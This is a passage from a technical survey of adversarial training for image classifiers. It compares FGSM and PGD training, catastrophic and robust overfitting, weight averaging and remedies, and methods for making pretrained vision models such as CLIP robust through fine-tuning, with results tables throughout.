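| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

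Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true when FGSM is compared with the robust accuracy that Mądry's group had published, but under the same training schedule, PGD's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher, and training took 69 minutes compared with 12 for FGSM.

Most of the paper's speed-up comes from using half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, rather than from the single-step attack. Mądry's original code took 83 hours on the same hardware. With these two changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes. Switching to FGSM cut this to six minutes.

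The paper also introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting". The collapse is visible on training images attacked with PGD, so testing a small batch from time to time is enough to detect it. Stopping training at that point preserves some robustness, but it leaves a partly trained network with poor clean accuracy.

### Why the single step stops working

The variety of perturbations does not seem to matter much in training, although Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by increasing it. FGSM without a random start moves every pixel by exactly 8/255, while a random start also produces smaller changes. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the effect of variety by forcing PGD training to use only perturbations that move every pixel by the full amount. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD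 training.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller, because clipping cuts off part of the step. At the recommended settings, the perturbation is about as long as one that moves every pixel by 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.6% reached with a random start, but only 36.4% with a step of 8/255. FGSM treats the loss as linear over the whole step, and the error from that assumption grows roughly with the square of the step's length.

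However, a smaller perturbation does not prevent collapse when the perturbation limit is large or training is long. The random start raised the largest limit at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued instead that random starts let training recover from a collapse. FGSM training without them also produced a robust model if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse.

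To see how the linear assumption fails, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation set around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In their FGSM run, the average loss under PGD stayed at most 5% above the loss under FGSM until about epoch 23. Then alignment dropped sharply, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

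A one-dimensional example shows how accuracy under the two attacks can move in opposite directions. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step taken, and suppose that the classifier's margin along the way is

m(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t)

The margin is 1 at the image (t = 0), and its slope there is −6, so FGSM's linear approximation gives a margin of −5 at the end of the step (t = 1). The actual margin there is 1. PGD with steps of a quarter reaches t = 0.5, where the margin is −0.5 and the classifier is wrong. With FGSM, the defender trains only on the point t = 1, where the classifier is already right, so the update does not correct the error at t = 0.5.

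Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a term that falls as gradient alignment rises. This keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to work, even at larger perturbation limits. GradAlign is slow because each update has to differentiate a gradient, and in a recent benchmark it took 80% as long as PGD training.

These experiments indicate that catastrophic overfitting comes mainly from the inner search. PGD training of the same network at the same perturbation limit did not collapse, and FGSM training began to collapse when FGSM stopped finding harmful perturbations.

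### What happens to the weights

The failed search does not explain why the weights move to a non-robust solution, or why later updates don't bring them back. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights themselves. Pan trained an 18-layer network with plain FGSM and saved two checkpoints every 100 batches. One held the current weights w, and the other held their running average w̄, which changes a little after every batch:

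w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, so the collapse looked instantaneous when measured once per epoch. Finer checkpoints showed PGD accuracy falling from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. A rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches narrowed the steepest part of the fall to 75 batches.

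The cosine between the two attack directions began to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy did. Measurements taken once per epoch would not reliably catch such a short warning. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, so a weak attack would have suggested that robustness was improving. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images that the network had classified by a small margin.

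Pan then looked at the weights between the averaged solution and the current one:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

At α = 0 this is the average, and at α = 1 it is the current network. Pan moved along this line for 12 pairs of checkpoints, some from before the collapse and some from after, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line. For the pairs from after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value, mostly beyond α = 0.6. The collapsed network's training loss was no lower than the average's. Its weights had drifted along a nearly flat stretch of the loss, where the gradient barely pushes them back towards the robust weights.

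The loss under FGSM stays flat along this line, but the true worst-case loss must rise, since PGD finds errors on most of the images that were robust at the start. Pan's result therefore fits the view that the inner search is at fault. It also indicates that the defender's update cannot restore the lost robustness, because it relies on the same search.

The loss may also look somewhat flatter than it is, because the training protocol uses label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. At the strength Pan used, even an ideal network has a loss of about 1.44, while random guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change is therefore a sizeable part of the range between these values.

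Pan attributes the stability of the average to noise that cancels out. Much of it may be delay, since the last 100 batches contribute only about 5% of w̄, but delay can't explain all of it. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from earlier experiments, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did, and in the other seven it never collapsed during training.

### Resetting the weights to their average

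If the average is still robust when the weights collapse, training can go back to it. Pan's guard works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the weights with their running average and continue training.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and stop after five.

The threshold has to be fairly exact. In healthy runs the measure never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while at the start of a collapse it fell by at least 9.6. Pan ran the same seed (the same sequence of random choices) with two thresholds. With a threshold of 8 points, the guard acted in time and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, it acted one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished with 7.94%.

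The guard does not stop plain FGSM training from failing, because the averaged weights eventually lose robustness too. With the guard, plain FGSM training reached only 38.34%. Pan also combined the guard with a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed, ending with over 92% clean accuracy and under 8% under AutoAttack. With it, none of the four collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%, close to the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes, it reached 20.47%, compared with 19.77%.

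These results are better evidence about the underlying method than about the resets. The guard never triggered a reset in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, and it did so in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard survived with it, but no reset occurred in that run, so it apparently survived by chance. In one of the unguarded collapses, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while test robustness disappeared, so the guard could not have detected that collapse. The best evidence for the reset is the single seed on which the guard triggered one. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no detector, brought that seed to 49.99%.

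### Other explanations of the collapse

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) look at the loss around each image instead of at the weights. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was unexpectedly high again at 6/255, much like the dip in the one-dimensional example. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes. Epsilon overfitting also explains abnormal adversarial examples, perturbed images with a lower loss than the originals, which earlier work had linked to the collapse. If the loss dips at exactly the step size used in training, the attack moves the image to where the loss is lowest.

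Their remedy is to vary the step size. The method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step. Let v be the second slope divided by the first, averaged over recent batches, so that v = 1 if the loss is linear. The largest step allowed in the next batch is

α* = α₀/(1 − v)

up to a fixed maximum, and each pixel's step is a random fraction of it. In the one-dimensional example, the slopes of the margin at t = 0 and t = 1 are −6 and 6, so v = −1. With α₀ set to the full step, the formula gives half a step, which is exactly the bottom of the dip. Training already computes both gradients, so the correction costs almost nothing. Teymourian and colleagues report that it prevented the collapse on a range of datasets and networks without retuning. The cosine between the same two gradients also gives a warning, and in one run it began to fall about 50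 batches before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separated.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whenever it appears. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify attacked images better than clean ones, as collapsed networks often do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacked images go through a separate pathway in the network, while clean images still go through the normal one.

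To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty for perturbations that resembled it. With a limit of 16/255, random-start FGSM training normally ended with 80.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, it did not collapse and reached 73.3% and 34.0% respectively. This is good evidence that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, but not that the network has two distinct pathways, since many other penalties also prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only temporarily. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average gave more lasting protection.

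These explanations are largely compatible with Pan's. A network that uses the perturbation to predict the label has a low FGSM loss, and if its loss also dips between the image and the end of the step, PGD can find errors that FGSM misses. The explanations still differ on what starts the process, and the experiments do not settle this because all of these signs appear within a few hundred batches of each other.

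### Single-step methods under the same conditions

Published results are hard to compare because so many remedies have been proposed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented about twenty methods and used each to train the same network three times, for 100 epochs per run and without additional images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results and adds the guarded method from Pan's later paper. The ± values are standard deviations between runs.

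| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min |
| Pan's guarded method | 79.7% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 63 min |
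| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

LIET removes label information during training, which fits the idea that the perturbation reveals the label. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images across a whole batch. Both come within half a point of PGD training's robust accuracy in less than half the time, though their clean accuracy is slightly lower. ELLE encourages a locally linear loss, but its results vary so much between runs that their average is not very informative.

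A method that is stable on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.4%, far below that of PGD training, while LIET remained competitive. Testing with weaker attacks can also miss a failure. A method called SSAT had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting

A stronger inner search prevents catastrophic overfitting, but robustness can still decline. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used Mądry's PGD training on CIFAR-10 to train a wide residual network for 200 epochs. Robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the network gets wrong, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error fell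 slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

Ordinary networks seldom behave this way. They usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, even after they fit the training images perfectly. With PGD training, Rice and colleagues found the decline on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
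| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On ImageNet, further training of a published robust network also raised its clean error, from 37.0% to 50.5%. The final errors varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting by where the failure appears. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on the training images under a stronger attack, whereas in robust overfitting it resists attacks on the training images but fails on test images under the same attack. FGSM training can produce both. With a random start and a step size of 7/255, it avoided catastrophic overfitting, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

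Robust overfitting is therefore mainly a failure to generalise. The search finds harmful perturbations and the updates correct them, but the corrections increasingly work only on the training images.

The discovery also changed how earlier comparisons should be read. TRADES reported a robust error of 43.4%, which seemed a large improvement on PGD training. But that checkpoint was taken soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. The best PGD checkpoint, on the same type of network and under the same attack, had an error of 42.3%. Much of TRADES's nine-point lead over PGD training on RobustBench probably comes from stopping training at a better time.

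### Early stopping and its rivals

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one. To choose it without looking at the test images, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and measured robust error on those. They compared this with several standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting, on an 18-layer network:

| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
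|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ₁ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ₂ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| 500,000 additional images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ₂ penalty. For early stopping, the final error is that of the checkpoint chosen on the held-out images.

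The penalties and image changes did no better than early stopping because no setting both prevented the decline and left the network accurate enough. Weak settings allowed robust overfitting to continue, while strong settings closed the gap between performance on training and test images by making the network worse on both. Even when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run, most remedies improved on early stopping by less than half a point.

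Additional images were the exception: they lowered the best robust error to 40.2% and largely eliminated the steady decline in robustness. Robust error still fluctuated by almost 10 points between epochs, so choosing a good checkpoint remained important.

Changing the learning rate more smoothly did not help either. The decline became more gradual, but the best checkpoint was worse than with a sudden cut in the rate. Larger networks lowered both the best and the final error but did not close the gap between them. Doubling the width of the wide network lowered the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

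Early stopping slightly lowers clean accuracy, which often keeps improving after robust accuracy peaks. In the table, the early-stopped network has 2.5 points more clean error than the one trained to the end with an ℓ₂ penalty.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

Other remedies are meant to find weights that generalise better. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly because the images differ. If the training loss near its minimum is a(w − w₀)² and the shift in w is 0.1, weights at the training minimum have an extra test loss of 0.01a. This is negligible for a flat minimum with a = 1 but equals 1 for a sharp minimum with a = 100.

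*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) turns this idea into a second inner maximisation. Let ρ(w) be the average loss on attacked images when the network has weights w. The method solves

min_w max_v ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

The perturbation v changes the weights, and its size in each layer is limited to a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, because a perturbation of fixed size would disrupt a layer with small weights far more than one with large weights. Each update first attacks the images as usual. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on those images, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If the weights are in a narrow valley of the loss, this move leads to a high loss even when the training loss was low before it, so the updates favour flatter regions.

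*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that the method improves robustness on test images and reduces robust overfitting but does not eliminate it. It also notes that averaging the weights over training can help. In Pan and Yao's comparison, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%.

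Another explanation for robust overfitting is label noise. Adversarial training keeps an image's original label at full confidence, even when the attack has made the image ambiguous or changed what it appears to show. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, this happened to about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, though the share may have been smaller for the less robust networks of 2020. A network can only fit such labels by memorising individual images, which does not help it on new ones. This would explain why robustness starts to decline after the learning rate is cut, since smaller steps let the network fit finer details. It would also explain why mixup, which softens the labels, reduces the decline.

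### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute the fault to the min-max problem itself. As in the derivation of TRADES, training replaces the count of errors with a smooth upper bound, here a suitably scaled cross-entropy loss. When the defender lowers this bound, it also limits the error, but the attacker can raise the bound without causing any error.

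Suppose there are ten classes, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. With perturbation A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and each of the rest 0.10. It still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21. With perturbation B, the network gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses A, even though only B causes an error.

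Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For an image with correct class y, let f_j be the network's score for class j before the scores become probabilities. The attacker maximises

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

over both the perturbation δ and the wrong class j. If the maximum is positive, the network misclassifies the perturbed image. If it is not, no allowed perturbation can make another class win. In the example, this quantity is negative for A and positive for B. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Since the two players no longer optimise the same function, one's gain is not exactly the other's loss, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

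Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. With ten classes and ten steps, that takes about 90 gradient computations per image before each update, compared with ten for PGD. Against nine leading models from RobustBench, a 30-step version came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack. AutoAttack's own targeted PGD did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps.

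Using BETA as the inner search during training gave the more interesting result. The table compares the best and last checkpoints of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Inner search in training | Clean (best, last) | 40-step PGD (best, last) | APGD (best, last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7%, 83.2% | 45.9%, 39.5% | 44.4%, 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6%, 81.4% | 47.8%, 42.9% | 43.3%, 41.3% |
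| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4%, 85.3% | 45.2%, 45.0% | 44.3%, 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1%, 81.7% | 49.2%, 48.7% | 45.3%, 45.3% |

With BETA, the last checkpoint was almost as robust as the best one. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective, which would mean the inner search is the cause after all.

The experiment supports this only in part. BETA removed the decline, but with the same number of steps its best checkpoint was no more robust than PGD's. Early stopping achieves the same robustness with a fraction of the computation, although the BETA network was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. The size of the decline is also uncertain. The last PGD-trained checkpoint lost 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. It also scored higher under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

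Changing the attack can reduce overfitting even if the original attack did not cause it, just as adding images does. If BETA's perturbations are simply harder to memorise, the underlying problem is still generalisation. Measuring how well the BETA network fits attacked training images late in training would help distinguish the two explanations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the argument, leaves open whether recent theory about margin-based losses applies to BETA.

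## Fine-tuning an accurate image model to make it robust

Someone who needs a robust classifier often has an accurate one already and wants to keep its accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the trained weights instead of random ones, then alternates between searching for adversarial examples and updating the model on them. The defender trains for fewer epochs than when starting from scratch and may keep most of the parameters fixed.

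An accurate model's clean loss is already close to its minimum, while its worst-case loss is very high. The first updates can therefore improve robustness a lot but clean accuracy hardly at all. The clean accuracy that remains depends on how much those updates change the model's weights.

### Starting weights and a short budget

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed a short run of PGD training on an ordinary network, with a learning rate that starts slowly and then decays fast. They proposed this because robust overfitting makes many later epochs of training from scratch harmful. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an eighth to a tenth of the computation.

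Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that fine-tuning can also fail badly when the model has the harder task of learning a new classification task and becoming robust to attacks on it at the same time. With perturbations of only 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. With larger perturbations, it fell below 5% in the worst cases.

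Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from the first epoch, but the attacks delayed learning. With perturbations of 4/255, accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech, a set of varied objects, around epoch 25 on a set of car models, and after epoch 30 on a set of aircraft models. Final clean accuracy was lower where the delay was longer. Part of the loss of clean accuracy may therefore come from the short training run, which leaves few epochs after learning begins.

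Their remedy is to start with no perturbation, increase it steadily, and train at full strength only in the last epochs. The table shows the results for a Swin transformer (a type of vision transformer) at a perturbation size of 4/255.

| Dataset | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Increasing: clean | Increasing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
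| Birds | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |
| Caltech | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |

On the aircraft and cars datasets, the schedule greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy. On the other three datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the limit, and by that measure the schedule is better on all five datasets.

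Catastrophic overfitting seems to be less of a danger in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, where FGSM training can collapse at perturbations of 7/255. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM fine-tuning of a Swin transformer on Caltech performed close to PGD up to perturbations of about 16/255, and its accuracy did not collapse during 40 epochs. This result covers only one model and one dataset.

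### Changing one parameter in twenty

If most weights stay where they are, the model might keep more of what it knows. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested this with a method called sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT):

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training from the pretrained weights. For each parameter, average the absolute size of its gradient on the attacked images.
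2. Select the 5% of parameters with the largest averages. In a transformer, only the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers are eligible.
3. Fine-tune on PGD examples for 40 epochs, changing only the selected parameters.

The update is the usual gradient step multiplied by a mask m, which is 1 for the selected parameters and 0 for the rest:

θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇_θ L)

Here η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask stays the same throughout fine-tuning. The selection makes sense because the gradients are uneven. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, the largest 5% of gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size on CIFAR-10.

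The table compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model and dataset | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.3%, 0% | 85.0%, 41.2% | 79.5%, 38.6% | 82.6%, 41.6% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.5%, 0% | 83.1%, 40.5% | 75.6%, 35.0% | 78.1%, 38.5% |
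| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.3%, 0% | 72.0%, 35.9% | 67.3%, 29.9% | 67.4%, 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.1%, 0% | 64.1%, 22.6% | 60.8%, 19.8% | 62.6%, 21.8% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 80.9%, 0% | 58.8%, 14.9% | 55.5%, 4.9% | 54.4%, 14.3% |

SAFT gets most of the robustness of full fine-tuning, and slightly exceeds it on ViT-B with CIFAR-10. But it loses more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning in every row, for example 13.7 points instead of 11.2 in the first. Changing a few influential weights is evidently enough to alter the model's predictions on clean images, and the frozen weights cannot adjust to compensate. With the TRADES loss, which includes a term for clean images, SAFT had higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning, 87.0% compared with 86.2%, and nearly equal robustness.

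The savings are also modest. On ViT-B, peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB because the optimiser stores nothing for frozen parameters. Training time stayed at about 4.8 hours because the inner search and the full gradient computation are still needed. LoRA took about 7.1 hours.

The choice of parameters matters. When Wang and colleagues trained a random 5% of parameters instead, ViT-B reached 52.3% clean accuracy and 11.9% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. Choosing parameters by the size of their gradients on clean images gave 54.3% and 25.4%. They conclude that the parameters SAFT selects are specific to robustness. However, all the runs used the same learning rate, and a gradient step moves a parameter in proportion to its gradient. The parameters in the other selections may have moved too little, and a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

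Another experiment also suggests that these parameters do more than provide robustness. Setting the top 5% to zero in a fully fine-tuned ViT-B reduced its PGD accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. The ranking also changes during fine-tuning. By the tenth epoch, only 56% of the parameters that would then have ranked in the top 5% were in the original mask.

*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a convolutional network's original filters and adds replacement filters trained on perturbed images. A unit then selects the old or new filters for each input. When it selects the old ones, the network can reproduce its original internal features. Wei and colleagues report that six pretrained models kept their clean accuracy. But their perturbed datasets contain blurred and shifted images, so the robustness figures are not comparable with accuracy under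 AutoAttack. An attacker who knew about the unit could also try to make it select the old filters.

### Limiting how far clean representations drift

Since freezing weights does not preserve a model's behaviour, other methods constrain its outputs. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) trains a student model to match, on each attacked image, a clean teacher model's prediction for the original image. Doing this directly lowered both clean and robust accuracy on an 18-layer network, perhaps because the teacher's predictions were too hard for such a small network to learn. The paper therefore softens those predictions and starts the student from the clean model's weights.

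A visual encoder outputs a vector called an embedding, which fine-tuning should preserve. CLIP, a widely used model, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its description get similar embeddings. It can classify an image by finding the class description with the most similar embedding, even for classes it never trained on. This is called zero-shot classification, and it fails if fine-tuning moves the image embeddings away from the matching text embeddings.

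FARE, an earlier method for making such encoders robust, needs no labels. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ_θ the one in training. FARE minimises the average over images of

max_{δ∈S} ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The attacker pushes the embedding of the perturbed image as far as possible from the original clean embedding, and the defender pulls it back.

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that clean accuracy drops sharply early in FARE training, and more so with larger perturbations. The formula suggests that this happens because the loss does not penalise drift in the clean embeddings until they are as far off as the attacked ones. At the start of training, the clean drift is zero and the attacked distance is large, so the encoder can lower the loss while its clean embeddings move a long way. Because S includes δ = 0, the loss can never be smaller than the clean drift,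 so driving the loss to zero would also remove the drift.

Adding a penalty on clean drift helped, but robustness gains still cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE sets a limit instead:

‖φ_θ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖² for almost every image x

With ρ = 0.1, a typical setting, an embedding of length 10 can move by at most √10, or about 3.2. Its cosine similarity to any text is then guaranteed to change by no more than 2√ρ ≈ 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1. This guarantee is too weak to ensure that the classification stays the same, so evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

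To enforce the limit, LORE gives each image a weight λ_ω(x) ≥ 0, computed by a small network with parameters ω, and solves

max_ω min_θ average of [ max_{δ∈S} ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² + λ_ω(x)·(‖φ_θ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²) ]

For each batch, PGD finds the perturbations, the encoder takes five gradient steps, and the small network takes one. The small network's step raises the weight for images that have drifted past the limit and lowers it for those still below it. This makes the weights a third player, which could cause cycles like those in the xy game. Khodabandeh and colleagues have no convergence proof, but in their runs the drift settled below the limit.

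They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two or three epochs and tested it on 13 other datasets. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy, with attacks of the same size as in training.

| Perturbation limit | FARE: clean | FARE: robust | LORE: clean | LORE: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 26.7% | 57.0% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 18.2% | 50.2% | 22.5% |

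The original CLIP had 64.0% clean accuracy and no robustness, so LORE still lost almost 14 points of clean accuracy at 4/255. The clean gain was larger for DINOv2, an image encoder with no text encoder. Its ViT-B version, trained and tested on ImageNet at 8/255, had 80.5% clean and 21.8% robust accuracy with LORE, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% with FARE. A smaller DINOv2 trained at 4/255 gained eight points of clean accuracy but no additional robustness at that limit.

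LORE is usually more robust as well, which is surprising because its constraint only limits the solutions it can choose from. With perfect optimisation, FARE would reach a robust training loss at least as low as LORE's. Khodabandeh and colleagues argue that the constraint steers training away from poor local minima. The two methods trained for the same number of epochs, but LORE takes five encoder steps per batch. If FARE took only one, as is usual, the extra steps may also explain some of LORE's advantage.

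### Inputs that lose their robustness

An average can rise while individual inputs get worse. Suppose we attack ten inputs before and after an update, and mark those on which the attack fails:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| New | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 70% |

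Robust accuracy rises by 20 points, but inputs 4 and 5, which were safe, are now vulnerable. The same two averages could occur with anywhere from zero to three safe inputs becoming vulnerable.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these losses robustness negative flips. Their regression rate is the share of all test inputs on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The attack runs separately on each model. In the example the rate is 2/10, or 20%. (Proving that an input is safe would take a verifier like those in the next section.)

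In a test of seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, between roughly 2% and 6% of the images became newly vulnerable each time a more robust model replaced a less robust one. In one case, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, from 58.45% to 59.35%, because 7.2% of the images became robust and 6.3% stopped being robust.

To limit such losses, let D₀ be the training inputs on which the old model resists attack. The constrained problem is

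minimise the robust error on all training inputs, subject to robust error on D₀ ≤ ε̂

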